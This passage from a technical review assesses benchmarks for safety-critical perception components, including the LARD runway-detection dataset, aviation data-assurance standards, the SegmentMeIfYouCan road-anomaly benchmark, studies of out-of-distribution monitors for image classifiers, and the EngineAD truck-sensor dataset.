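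Automatic labeling avoids mistakes by tired or careless annotators. However, the runway coordinates depend on a learned detector that can be wrong, and a mistake in one runway's coordinates affects every image of that runway from the same program. Bougacha and colleagues call the corrected coordinates highly accurate but don't report a measured error.

The team started with the 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite pictures, which left 260 airports and about 980 runways. Rendering 30 poses per runway in five programs should have produced nearly 150,000 images, but the team kept about 110,000, from 18,000 for Bing Maps to 26,000 for Flight Simulator. Some discarded poses were inside hillsides or below the ground. In other discarded images, the runway rippled up and down, or its markings were badly degraded or missing.

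Removing images of rippling runways is clearly right, because no such runway exists. The case for removing images with faded markings is weaker. Some fading is a fault of the satellite image, but paint on real runways also wears off, so a test set without worn markings is easier than real conditions. ImageNet's filtering removed difficult pictures in a similar way, because it kept only those on which enough workers agreed.

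LARD puts about half its airports in the training set and half in the test set, so no test runway appears in the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research that shows why this matters. It used nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets whose training and test recordings often show the same places. When researchers separated the recordings by location, map-making programs performed significantly worse, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best became doubtful.

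An image of a large airport may show several runways. The generator labels a runway "In ODD" (operational design domain) if the aircraft is within the permitted ranges for landing on it. If some quantity is outside its range but within twice the limit, the label is "Extended ODD". This margin exists partly because the five programs place runways slightly differently, which can move a pose near the boundary across it.

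Suppose an aircraft is lined up with one runway and a parallel runway lies 300 metres to the side. From 6 km away, the parallel runway is 2.9 degrees off-centre, which is inside the domain. At 4 km the angle is 4.3 degrees, which puts the runway in the margin. At 2.5 km the angle is 6.8 degrees and the runway gets neither label, although both runways look normal in all three images.

When two parallel runways are both inside the domain, detecting either one counts as correct. The detector doesn't have to identify the one the aircraft is cleared to land on, and Cappi and colleagues doubt that an object detector could do so without help. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover the risk of landing on the wrong parallel runway, which the rest of the system has to prevent.

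### The extended detection score

A detector attaches a confidence to each box it draws. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the box of a labelled runway enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled runways it finds. Average precision summarises the trade-off between them as the required confidence varies. Researchers usually report its mean over all classes of object, abbreviated mAP. LARD has one class, so the mean is the average precision for runways.

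The margin creates a difficulty for this score. If the margin runways do not count as real runways, a detector that finds one gets a false alarm. If they do count, a detector that ignores one gets a miss. Neither penalty seems fair for a runway just beyond the boundary. Bougacha and colleagues therefore define an extended score. Let I be the set of runways inside the domain and E the set in the margin. Then

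e-mAP = the largest value of mAP(I ∪ J) for any subset J of E.

The scorer counts whichever margin runways give the detector's output the highest score, so neither finding nor missing a margin runway lowers the score any longer. This is sensible for comparing detectors on their main job, but the score can't be used to tell whether a detector behaves consistently when an aircraft strays slightly off course.

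The first experiment compared two YOLOv8 detectors. One learned to find only runways inside the domain, and the other also learned to find those in the margin. The scores are percentages.

| Runways labelled in training | mAP, inside the domain | mAP, with all margin runways | e-mAP | Margin runways found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain only | 69.7 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 4,632 of 8,178 |
| Inside and in the margin | 62.7 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 7,808 of 8,178 |

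Bougacha and colleagues conclude that adding margin runways to the training data makes a detector slightly less precise in the core of the domain and much better around the edge. The loss in the core may be smaller than it appears in the first column, because every margin runway detected there counts as a false alarm, and the detector trained on both kinds finds 95 percent of them. The extended score removes this penalty, and on it this detector scores one point higher than the one trained without margin runways.

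One of the published extended scores is lower than the definition allows. The extended score is calculated with whichever subset of margin runways gives the highest result, and that subset can be empty, so it can never be lower than the ordinary score for runways inside the domain. Yet the detector trained only on the domain has an extended score of 68.8 and an ordinary score of 69.7. The number of runways counted suggests that the scorer added every margin runway the detector had found instead of searching for the best subset. The difference is too small to affect the main result, but a benchmark's published code should match its formula.

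### Finding a runway and placing the box

Scores near 70 percent are averages over increasingly strict overlap requirements. The detector trained only on the domain scores 96.7 percent when 50 percent overlap is enough and 81.2 percent when 75 percent is required. It therefore seems to find most runways and to lose most of its points because of slightly inaccurate boxes.

This is not surprising at long range. The images are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and cover a 60-degree field of view. From 6 km away on a 3-degree descent, a runway 45 metres wide and 3 km long fills only about 7 by 16 pixels. A box one pixel too large on every side has an overlap of about 70 percent, so it passes at the 50 percent level and fails at 75. A box one pixel too small on every side has an overlap of about 60 percent and also passes at 50, but it cuts off both ends of the runway, including the corners that the next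 stage needs. The larger box is what Cappi and colleagues asked for. A better score for this system would penalise missing corners much more than spare pixels.

Average precision is also hard to use in a safety argument because it combines results at many confidence levels, while an aircraft would presumably use one fixed level. An engineer needs to know how many runways the detector misses at that level and how many false runways it reports. The detector trained only on the domain drew 80,002 boxes, and at least 21,760 of them matched no labelled runway. Some of these may show real runways too far outside the domain to have a label, and many may have had low confidence, but the published scores do not separate these cases.

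### Training on one image source or several

For the second experiment, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with a newer design, YOLOv11. They trained five detectors on one image source each, five on all but one of the sources, and one on all five sources. They tested every detector on images from each source.

The detector trained on all the sources had the best average score, and leaving out any one source made the average worse. Among the detectors trained on a single source, the Google Earth Studio detector did best and the X-Plane detector did worst. The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images and badly on all the others, so it had apparently learned features specific to how X-Plane draws runways. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps transferred fairly well to each other, which makes sense because both programs lay flat satellite photographs on the ground. Google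 Earth Studio adds three-dimensional buildings to its satellite photographs, which may explain why its detector did better on the other sources.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the variety of sources from that of the number of images. A detector trained on one source had roughly a fifth as many images as the detector trained on all five, which may explain part of its disadvantage. A fairer comparison would give each detector the same number of images. The difference between the X-Plane and Google Earth Studio detectors is more convincing because the sources contributed broadly similar numbers of images.

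These results also matter for real flights, since a camera on an aircraft is in effect a sixth source. If a detector trained on X-Plane images can fail on Bing Maps images of the same airports from the same poses, a detector trained on simulated images can fail on real ones. The best available estimate of that drop in performance comes from the detectors trained on four sources and tested on the one left out. Encouragingly, they performed almost as well as the detector trained on all five. But all five sources are computer renderings, and some use similar satellite photographs, so the drop may well be larger with a real camera.

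### Deriving a dataset from an operational domain

Cappi and colleagues used the first version of LARD to develop a general method for deriving an image dataset from an operational domain defined by distances, angles and weather.

Aviation experts first state the conditions in which the whole system must work. For LARD, these are ranges of position and orientation. Engineers then divide the system's job among its components, including the runway detector, and may have to narrow the detector's domain. Cappi and colleagues limited it to images with one fully visible runway because they didn't expect a detector to choose between parallel runways. They stress that engineers must report each restriction to the people responsible for the whole system, who may need to change the design.

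The next step is to translate the domain into properties of images. Engineers can use the permitted poses and the camera's focal length to calculate where a runway may appear in the image, how large it will be and what shape it will have. They express a weather condition as a range of brightness and contrast.

Cappi and colleagues use experts' knowledge of what a runway looks like to sort visual features by how much a detector should rely on them. The four-sided shape and the main markings are essential. Tyre marks and the control tower help people recognise a runway, but the detector should still work without them. The colour of nearby fields should make no difference, so a detector that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Cars and a central barrier are evidence that the object is a motorway.

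The engineers then write requirements for the data and check the dataset against them. Cappi and colleagues use four:

| Requirement | Question for LARD |
|---|---|
| Suitable source | Are simulated images close enough to what a real camera records? |
| Completeness | Do the images cover every part of the domain? |
| Representativeness | Does each property have the intended distribution? |
| Accuracy | Are the corners where the labels put them? |

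The checks on LARD are much weaker than the method. To check completeness, Cappi and colleagues plot the aircraft positions and airport locations, which show a good spread. To check representativeness, they assume that the test set represents the domain and then show that the training set resembles the test set. Since the same generator made nearly all the images in both, the two sets would resemble each other even if both were unrealistic. They leave for future work the question of whether simulated images are suitable.

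LARD also acknowledges that the data shaped the domain, which was restricted to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. This is acceptable, and much better than claiming a broad domain and testing a small part of it. But any system approved on such evidence would have to be used only in clear daylight, and someone would have to check that a landing system with that limit is still useful.

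### Data requirements in aviation and automotive standards

Cappi and colleagues designed their method to fit ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing it with SAE International, which calls it ARP6983. The draft calls for traceability in both directions, meaning that engineers should be able to trace every part of the operational domain to data that cover it, and all the data back to some part of the domain. They can then find gaps in the dataset and images that fall outside the domain.

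The standard, ED-324, is late; an older page on EUROCAE's website gave the end of 2025 as the target for publication. EUROCAE asked for comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and a presentation that month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a new target of June 2026. According to the presentation, the first edition would cover only supervised learning in which the model does not change during use, and only the lower and middle levels of criticality. A system that could cause a crash on landing might well need a higher level. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from June, still lists ED-324 as under development, and the working group's page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

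European regulation is also unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act. A further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). In a paper for a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and for a clear link between this evidence and the aircraft's safety assessment.

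Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification that is not yet a full international standard. Abbaspour and colleagues explain how it connects data to safety. Engineers map each safety requirement and each part of the operational domain to dataset requirements. They then look for ways the dataset could cause harm, for example by lacking pedestrians at night, and add requirements to prevent that harm.

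Abbaspour and colleagues' example requirements are easy to check but only weakly connected to safety. One requires a real-world test set of at least 2,200 frames. Another requires at least 10,000 fully annotated training and validation images, so a dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations. Reviewers also have to confirm that each requirement traces back to one for the whole AI system and that 10,000 images are statistically adequate, but Abbaspour and colleagues give no calculation for either number.

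A stronger trace would start from the permitted failure rate. If a safety assessment allowed the detector to lose the runway for a dangerous length of time in one approach out of 1,000, the 3/n rule would require data from about 3,000 independent approaches without such a failure. Engineers could recalculate this number if the assessment changed, but they cannot recalculate a figure like 2,200 because its origin is not stated.

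### How low a failure rate LARD could demonstrate

About half of LARD's images, or 55,000, are for testing. They are not independent, since up to five can share a pose and up to 150 can share a runway. If they were independent, a detector that found the runway in all of them would probably have a failure rate below about 0.005 percent per image. The table shows how this bound changes with what one treats as an independent test.

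| Independent unit | Approximate number | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Test image | 55,000 | 0.005% |
| Pose | 14,700 | 0.02% |
| Runway | 490 | 0.6% |
| Strip of tarmac | 245 | 1.2% |
| Airport | 130 | 2.3% |

The table includes a row for strips because LARD seems to count each strip twice, once for each landing direction. An example file for Toulouse lists four runways, which are the opposite ends of two strips. The two ends of a strip are different tests because they have separate markings and different views, but they share a surface, surroundings and often a satellite photograph.

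In the lower rows, the bound applies to the share of runways or airports at which the detector would fail on at least one such image. For a single image, the right figure probably lies between the first and third rows. The relevant number is close to 490 if one unusual surface confuses the detector from every angle, and closer to 14,700 if failures depend mostly on the pose.

At about 70 metres per second, an airliner takes around 80 seconds to fly through the domain, and a camera taking ten pictures a second would record about 800 images. A failure rate of 0.005 percent would mean missing the runway in about one image every 25 approaches, while a rate of 0.6 percent would mean missing it in about five images per approach. LARD's images are taken from separate random poses instead of along continuous approaches, so the test can't show whether misses would occur singly or in long runs.

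Adding more images of the same runways would therefore help little. Aviation has an advantage over driving because the world has a finite list of runways, and an airline could restrict the system to runways where engineers have tested it. The bound for unfamiliar airports would then matter less, and the main question would be how the same runways look in different light and weather.

### What the dataset lacks

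Version 2 of LARD is still restricted to clear daylight. Satellite-based programs cannot simulate clouds, and they handle night poorly. X-Plane and Flight Simulator can simulate both clouds and night, and Bougacha and colleagues plan extra sets of images with clouds, bad weather, darkness and different seasons. Researchers could use these sets to test a detector in the conditions where pilots need the most help, though the images would come from only two of the five sources.

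LARD also has very few real images. The first version has 103 real frames showing 38 runways, so a perfect result would only show that the failure rate is below about 3 percent per frame, or 8 percent if each runway counts once. The most useful frames show five runways that also appear in the simulated training set. Because the runways are the same, a drop in performance on these frames suggests that the difference between simulated and real images affects the model. The comparison is less exact for real frames from passenger aircraft, which come without the camera's position or settings. The published experiments on version 2 use no real footage.

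The score gives every missed runway the same weight, even though a miss at 6 km leaves more than a minute to recover and one at 300 metres leaves only a few seconds. The three distance segments are an obvious choice of scenarios for assigning severities, as in the National Academies' risk formula. Each segment has about 18,000 test images, so the dataset could already support separate results, which Bougacha and colleagues intend to report.

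Every camera pose in LARD is on the approach to a runway, so the dataset contains no deliberate examples of motorways, canals or taxiways without a runway in view. The score counts false boxes drawn beside a real runway, but the benchmark cannot measure how often a detector reports a runway when none is in view. Such an error could be worse than a miss, because later stages would calculate a false position from it.

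### What a supervised benchmark should contain

The parts of LARD most worth copying are the numerical ranges for the operational domain, the domain label on each object, and the split by location. Another benchmark for a supervised component should add the severities and the range of scenario mixes that the National Academies propose. It should also contain continuous sequences, scenes without the target object, and enough real recordings to check the simulated ones. Its results should include the misses and false alarms in each scenario at a fixed confidence level, and the number of independent places or events each figure is based on.

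Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, argue that testing every possible real situation is infeasible, so engineers have to limit the test data while still covering the critical inputs. LARD's uniform sampling covers position and orientation well, but it adds no extra images for the poses or runways most likely to cause problems. Once a first round of tests has found such cases, the generator could easily produce more of them.

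Developers can decide how much training data to collect by plotting the learning curve that the National Academies recommend, starting from a small exploratory sample. They may also find that a less accurate component is good enough if adding a backup elsewhere in the system costs less than collecting more data.

For LARD, the learning curve should plot errors against the number of airports, not images. Suppose that a detector trained on 32 airports missed 4 percent of runways and one trained on 128 missed 2 percent (these numbers are invented). If errors kept halving whenever the number of airports quadrupled, reaching 1 percent would take 512 airports, about twice as many as LARD has. Adding poses at the existing airports could produce a much flatter curve and give the false impression that more data would not help. If adding airports does not reduce errors either, the limit may be the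 camera. A runway that is 7 pixels wide needs a higher-resolution camera to show more detail, however many training images there are.

The National Academies also want a separate team to verify the component, using its own data collected to its own requirements. LARD's test airports do not appear in its training set, but the same people chose both sets of airports and made the images with the same five programs. If they overlooked something, such as worn markings, it is probably missing from both the training and test sets. The test labels are also public, so developers can tune their detectors to them.

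A separate team could start by altering images that the detector already handles correctly. The National Academies suggest changing backgrounds or other irrelevant details to expose shortcuts, and Cappi and colleagues' list of runway features shows what to change. The team might remove the tyre marks or turn green fields brown, and the detector should still find the runway. The team should also film approaches at airports of its own choosing, in weather that the simulators render badly, such as light haze, if the domain permits it. If the team kept these recordings private and released only the scores, developers could not tune their detectors to the recordings.

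## Road-obstacle datasets: benchmarks for novelty detection

The National Academies call collecting data for a novelty detector paradoxical. The detector must raise an alarm at things missing from the training data, such as the mattress on the motorway. But anyone who can collect pictures of mattresses on roads will usually want to train the object detector on them, and after that mattresses are no longer novel. For LARD, it was possible to list the conditions that a runway detector should handle, but nobody can list unforeseen objects in advance.

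### Holding out kinds of object

Researchers usually get around the paradox by treating some known kinds of object as unknown. They train the component and its novelty detector without those kinds, then count how many of them the detector flags. BDD-Anomaly, for example, takes its images from the BDD100K driving videos and treats trains, motorcycles and bicycles as novel. Its training data excludes bicycle images, although *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) also uses a variant that treats bicycles as known.

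Researchers have to hold out whole kinds of obstacles from training, not just individual pictures. If half the mattress pictures are used for training and half for testing, the test pictures are new but still show a kind of obstacle that was in the training data.

The National Academies also suggest plotting a learning curve. Engineers train the novelty detector with 5, 10 and then 20 known novelties, measure its error rate on held-out novelties each time, and extrapolate. But both the curve and the error rate are reliable only if future novelties resemble the held-out ones, which nobody can test before deployment.

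The assumption matters because these detectors compare a network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of familiar ones. The Academies call networks "lazy" because they represent only what their training task requires. If every lorry in the training images was upright, the network did not need to represent a lorry's orientation. Its representation of an overturned lorry may therefore be much like that of an ordinary one, and the detector may not flag it. A test set of held-out animals, however large, would not expose this weakness.

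Even if the assumption holds, the number of obstacle kinds in a test limits what can be concluded from it. The n in the 3/n rule is the number of kinds, not images, because a thousand pictures of one sleigh are little evidence of whether a detector will find tree stumps. A detector that catches all 30 held-out kinds could still miss about one kind in ten.

Data from deployment can provide a partial check. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of kinds recorded exactly once by the total number of novelties recorded. The result approximates the chance that the next novelty will be of an unrecorded kind. If a fleet logged 400 novel objects and 40 of them were the only one of their kind, the next novel object would have roughly a one in ten chance of being of a kind missing from the log. The true figure could be higher, because a log contains only the novelties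 that a person or system noticed.

### The two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan

The best-known public benchmark of this type for driving is *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021). It tests segmentation, in which a program labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. An object is an anomaly if it fits none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, the dataset used to train most street-scene segmentation networks. A car in an unusual colour is still a car, so it does not count as an anomaly.

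The anomaly track has 100 test images from the web, 68 of them newly collected and the rest from an earlier dataset. Each shows a different scene with at least one anomaly, such as an animal or an unfamiliar vehicle, which can appear anywhere in the image.

The obstacle track has 327 images, 222 of which the researchers photographed themselves. Objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps lie on the road ahead, and the program has to separate them from drivable road. An obstacle counts whether or not it belongs to a known class. This avoids arguments about whether a rickshaw is a kind of car, and it is closer to what driving requires. However, all the obstacles the researchers chose would also count as anomalies.

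At least three people reviewed each labelled image. The images are public but the labels are not, so teams send their predictions to a server, which scores them for a public ranking. This makes tuning to the test harder than it was on ImageNet's validation images, whose labels anyone could download. But anyone can still look through the 100 anomaly images, see which kinds of object appear, such as particular animals, and collect more pictures of them. The rules let teams choose their own training data, including pictures of objects outside the Cityscapes classes, so a program may already have been trained on the kinds of object that the test treats as new.

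The table compares the benchmark with older datasets, using counts from Chan and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the number of kinds of obstacle in each dataset, and it assumes that those kinds are a random sample of future ones. It gives the 95 percent upper bound on the share of future kinds that a detector could still miss after catching every kind in the dataset.

| Dataset | Kinds of object | Scenes | Labelled regions | Share of kinds it might still miss |
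|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 26 | 100 | 262 | 11% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 31 | 8 | 388 | 9% |
| LostAndFound, test set | 9 | 13 | 1,864 | 28% |
| Fishyscapes, real validation images | 7 | 12 | 165 | 35% |
| Small Obstacle, test set | 6 | 2 | 1,203 | 39% |
| BDD-Anomaly, test set | 3 | 810 | 1,231 | 63% |

The anomaly track is a stronger test of novelty detection than LostAndFound because it has about three times as many kinds of object, although it has a seventh as many labelled regions. LostAndFound has less variety because many of its images are neighbouring frames of the same videos.

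### Scores per pixel

A segmentation program gives each pixel an anomaly score and flags pixels that score above a chosen threshold as anomalous. The benchmark's main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It works like LARD's average precision, but with pixels instead of boxes. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the program flags.

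A perfect program scores 100 percent. One that assigns scores at random gets roughly the share of anomalous pixels in the evaluated area, which is 14 percent in the anomaly track and 0.3 percent in the obstacle track. Similar scores can therefore mean very different things in the two tracks. A method based on Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure of how far an input lies from the training data, scored 20.0 percent on anomalies, which is slightly better than chance, and 20.9 percent on obstacles, which is almost 70 times the chance score.

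The benchmark also reports the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection, which is the share of ordinary pixels the program flags when its threshold is just low enough to flag 95 percent of the anomalous pixels. Chan and colleagues include this score "to consider the safety point of view". But the score allows the program to miss the other 5 percent, and a program that could find them gets no extra credit.

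The missed pixels can also make up whole objects. Anomalies in this track range from 0.5 to 40 percent of the image. A program could find one object that fills 40 percent of its image, miss four that each fill 0.5 percent of theirs, and still detect 95 percent of the anomalous pixels. Small regions are often distant objects, which a car needs to detect early enough to stop.

A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading, because road pixels far outnumber obstacle pixels. The best program in 2021 had a rate of 0.8 percent on the obstacle track. The evaluated road covers 39 percent of the average image and the obstacles cover 0.12 percent, so at the threshold that gives this rate, the program flags nearly three road pixels for every obstacle pixel it finds.

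### Scores per object

To stop large objects from dominating, the benchmark also scores connected regions of anomalous pixels. Let k be a true region, P(k) all the predicted regions that touch it, and A(k) the pixels that belong to other true regions. The adjusted overlap is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P(k)| / |(k ∪ P(k)) \ A(k)|,

where the bars count pixels and the backslash means "leaving out". Without the last term, this would be the ordinary overlap score that LARD uses. The adjustment matters when one predicted region covers two boxes lying side by side. Ordinary overlap penalises the program for failing to separate them, but a car has to avoid both boxes and gains little from knowing that there are two.

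A true region counts as found if its adjusted overlap exceeds a threshold. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if the share of it that is really anomalous does not exceed the same threshold. The scorer combines these counts as

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

and averages F1 over eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

### Results from 2021 onwards

Five of the first eleven methods show the pattern. All figures are percentages, and the false-alarm rates are those at 95 percent detection.

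| Method | Extra training images of other objects | Anomalies: area / false alarms / F1 | Obstacles: area / false alarms / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | no | 28.0 / 72.0 / 5.9 | 15.7 / 16.6 / 6.9 |
| Embedding density | no | 37.5 / 70.8 / 9.2 | 0.8 / 46.4 / 2.4 |
| Image resynthesis | no | 52.3 / 25.9 / 12.9 | 37.2 / 4.7 / 9.5 |
| SynBoost | yes | 56.4 / 61.9 / 11.5 | 70.3 / 3.1 / 40.4 |
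| Maximised entropy | yes | 85.5 / 15.0 / 34.5 | 85.1 / 0.8 / 54.2 |

Maximum softmax treats low confidence in the most likely class as a sign of novelty. It does badly because networks often assign high confidence to objects absent from their training data. Embedding density measures how common the network's internal values are in the training data. Image resynthesis redraws the scene from the network's predicted labels and checks where the result differs from the photograph. SynBoost builds on this method. Maximised entropy trains the network to make low-confidence predictions for objects in a separate image collection.

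The winner was therefore trained on examples of novel objects, though not necessarily the kinds in the test. This is a legitimate way to build a detector, but it makes the score harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much it depends on the extra pictures resembling the test objects.

The scores per object are much worse than those per pixel. Maximised entropy had a per-pixel area of about 85 percent on both tracks, but even at the most lenient overlap threshold it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, or 35 percent, and raised 151 false alarms in 327 images. At that rate, it would raise more than 16,000 false alarms an hour on ordinary roads with a camera taking ten pictures a second. The real rate could be quite different, since the test roads were chosen to be varied and every obstacle was placed deliberately. The benchmark contains no long stretches of uneventful driving, so it cannot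 be used to measure that rate.

Even these results are somewhat inflated, because the benchmark by default turns pixel scores into regions using the threshold that works best on the test set, which is not possible for a car on the road. Teams may submit their own regions instead.

The ranking also depends on which novelties are in the test. Embedding density beat maximum softmax on anomalies but did much worse on obstacles, where the variety of road surfaces caused errors. On the real images in Fishyscapes, SynBoost had an area of 64.9 percent and maximised entropy 44.3 percent, the reverse of their order on both tracks here. A score on one collection of novelties therefore cannot be assumed to carry over to another.

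Scores have risen since then. In March 2024, *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* reported that its method, ContMAV, came first on three of the public ranking's five scores, including the false-alarm rate and F1. But it came fourth on the area under the curve and sixth on adjusted overlap, so which method looks best depends on the score used.

The current record is uncertain. Wizwand's *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, an undated page from a benchmark-results website, lists best areas of 96.3 percent for anomalies and 94.2 for obstacles. Another undated Wizwand list gives 93.8 and 95.3 for the test sets. If either is roughly right, the main pixel score is close to its maximum. The second list gives best average overlaps of only 60.4 and 61.4 percent, compared with 49.2 and 57.6 in 2021, so methods can still improve a lot at outlining whole objects.

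Chan and colleagues rightly warn that the benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment" and comes nowhere near covering every type of anomaly. Even a score of 100 percent would not show that a model is fit for deployment.

### Fishyscapes, CODA and newer datasets

Fishyscapes, an earlier benchmark with a public ranking, combines real images from LostAndFound with street scenes that have synthetic objects inserted. Inserting objects easily adds variety, and the labels are exact because the software records which pixels it changed, but a detector may learn to spot the editing instead of the object. The real images avoid this problem, but they come from Germany in clear weather and show only seven kinds of object.

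LostAndFound labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images, so a program that correctly recognises a child as a person would lose points. Chan and colleagues removed the images with these labels before using the dataset.

CODA, a collection of real road images with unusual objects, helps identify which objects a detector overlooks. If developers train a detector on it, as they can with any published collection, its objects are no longer a fair test of novelty for that detector.

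*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, which it describes as the first benchmark designed to combine varied weather, complicated traffic scenes and a broad range of anomalies. SegmentMeIfYouCan had 85 extra images taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but its experiments excluded them because they differed too much from the rest. Mixing weather with new objects is realistic, but the labels must then indicate which of the two is present, since an alarm caused by fog does not show that the detector would notice an unfamiliar object.

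*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) presents ISSU, which has its own training set and two test sets, "Static" and "Temporal". The temporal set presumably consists of video, which researchers need to measure how long a detector misses an object. ISSU labels ordinary classes, such as road, person and car, as well as anomalies, so users can check on the same data whether the segmentation network was wrong and whether the novelty detector raised an alarm.

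Most of these datasets use only a camera. The Small Obstacle dataset, recorded in India, adds a laser scanner, which can detect an object sticking up from the road without identifying it. Chan and colleagues ran their camera-only methods on this dataset, and all of them did poorly, partly because it was deliberately recorded in conditions that are hard for cameras, such as low light. The result is therefore weak evidence about the methods, but it is a good argument for testing the sensors together.

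### Three monitors on 79 datasets

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, a result that is widely quoted.

The component under protection was LeNet, a small image classifier with about 100,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on German traffic signs or on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs and cars. Each monitor looked at a different part of the process:

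- ALOOC tries to redraw the input as a familiar image and raises an alarm if the copy is poor.
- Outside-the-box records the range of values inside the network during training and raises an alarm when a new input falls outside it.
- ODIN adjusts the network's confidence and raises an alarm when the result is too low.

When a monitor raised an alarm, it cancelled the classifier's answer. The researchers measured the monitors mainly by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 for a monitor that is always wrong, through 0 for guessing, to 1 for always right. It is stricter than accuracy. If 80 percent of images are ordinary, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 80 percent accurate but scores 0 on this measure.

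When German signs were familiar and Belgian signs were new, the outside-the-box monitor did best, with a coefficient of 0.23. It caught about 90 percent of the Belgian signs but also flagged 61 percent of the German ones. Across all tests with new classes, coefficients ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. On the familiar German signs, adding a monitor lowered the classifier's coefficient from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the monitors cancelled many correct answers.

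The headline is too broad, though, because only 3 of the 79 datasets contain new classes. The other 76 contain familiar classes altered by noise, rotation, simulated weather or deliberate attack, so the study is mostly about distribution shift. There were also some successes. For example, ALOOC had a coefficient of 0.81 on German signs in heavy simulated snow, although it had −0.28 in heavy fog.

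The test with Belgian signs may also be unfair. European countries share many sign designs, so it is reasonable for a monitor to treat a Belgian stop sign as familiar.

Some of the published error rates look wrong as well. Only the altered images differ between heavy snow and heavy fog, so each monitor's miss rate should change and its false-alarm rate on ordinary images should stay the same. In the published results, nearly every monitor's false-alarm rate changes and its miss rate stays the same. The two kinds of image were probably swapped in the calculation, in which case some of the coefficients may have the wrong sign.

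The most important dispute is over how to set the alarm threshold. Ferreira and colleagues used only ordinary data, because a developer does not know what novelties will arrive, and they criticise ODIN's inventors for calibrating it on novel examples. They acknowledge that this made the monitors perform drastically worse. Their choice is the realistic one, but it means that a poor result could reflect a monitor's inability to tell new from familiar, a badly placed threshold, or both. Reporting the area under a curve alongside the result at a fixed threshold would distinguish the two faults.

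Hodge and colleagues report that Averly and Chao compared several confidence-based methods in 2023 and found that none was best on every dataset or model, though maximum softmax was best overall. This agrees with Ferreira and colleagues, who found no significant difference between their three monitors. The evidence from larger models is more hopeful. Fort and colleagues showed in 2021 that CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions, could detect new classes that closely resemble familiar ones with over 90 percent accuracy. But they gave CLIP the names of the new classes, which a carmaker would not have for an unforeseen object.

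Large models create a new problem for held-out tests because their training data, drawn from huge collections of web images, may already include the supposedly novel objects. Hodge and colleagues call this information leakage. SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly images also came from the web. A high score from such a model may show that it can recognize a zebra, which is useful on the road, but it does not show how the model would handle an object absent from its training images.

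### Inputs near to and far from the training data

Researchers distinguish novelties by how much they resemble the training data. For a program trained on European traffic signs, a photograph of a frog is far from the training data, and a sign from a neighbouring country is near. Hodge and colleagues describe the gap in performance between far and near inputs as an open problem. Near inputs are harder to detect because they can have the same texture and shape as familiar objects but a different meaning.

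Adding easy cases can raise an average over near and far inputs as high as one likes, so a benchmark should report the two separately. Contrary to the usual pattern, Ferreira and colleagues found that outside-the-box did slightly worse on the far inputs (German signs against CIFAR-10) than on the near ones. The most likely explanation is that a monitor with a poor threshold fails on both kinds of input.

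An input's distance from the training data also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat "novel" as if it meant "unsafe". Their example, from earlier work, is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is very unlike the network's training data, but the robot should carry on as normal. On the road, a parade float is far from anything in Cityscapes, but a car that mistakes it for a lorry will still stop. A speed-limit sign in an unfamiliar format is close to the training data, yet misreading it could be much worse.

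The same problem arises for learned controllers, where the novelty may be in how the world responds to an action. For example, tyres may grip less than they did in training.

### Engine faults: a benchmark without images

*EngineAD* (Hojjati, Roth and colleagues, 2026) is a novelty-detection dataset that uses sensor recordings instead of camera images. The recordings come from 25 commercial trucks of the same model over six months. Thirteen sensors measured quantities such as pressure, temperature and fuel rate once a second, and the researchers cut the recordings into five-minute segments. Technicians studied the sensor traces and maintenance reports and marked the segments that showed signs of a developing engine fault.

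The test is a stricter form of novelty detection than the road benchmarks. For each truck, the researchers trained nine detectors on 70 percent of its normal segments, with no examples of faults. They tested them on the remaining normal segments and all the faulty ones. For methods that needed a threshold, they set it so that 5 percent of the training segments raised an alarm.

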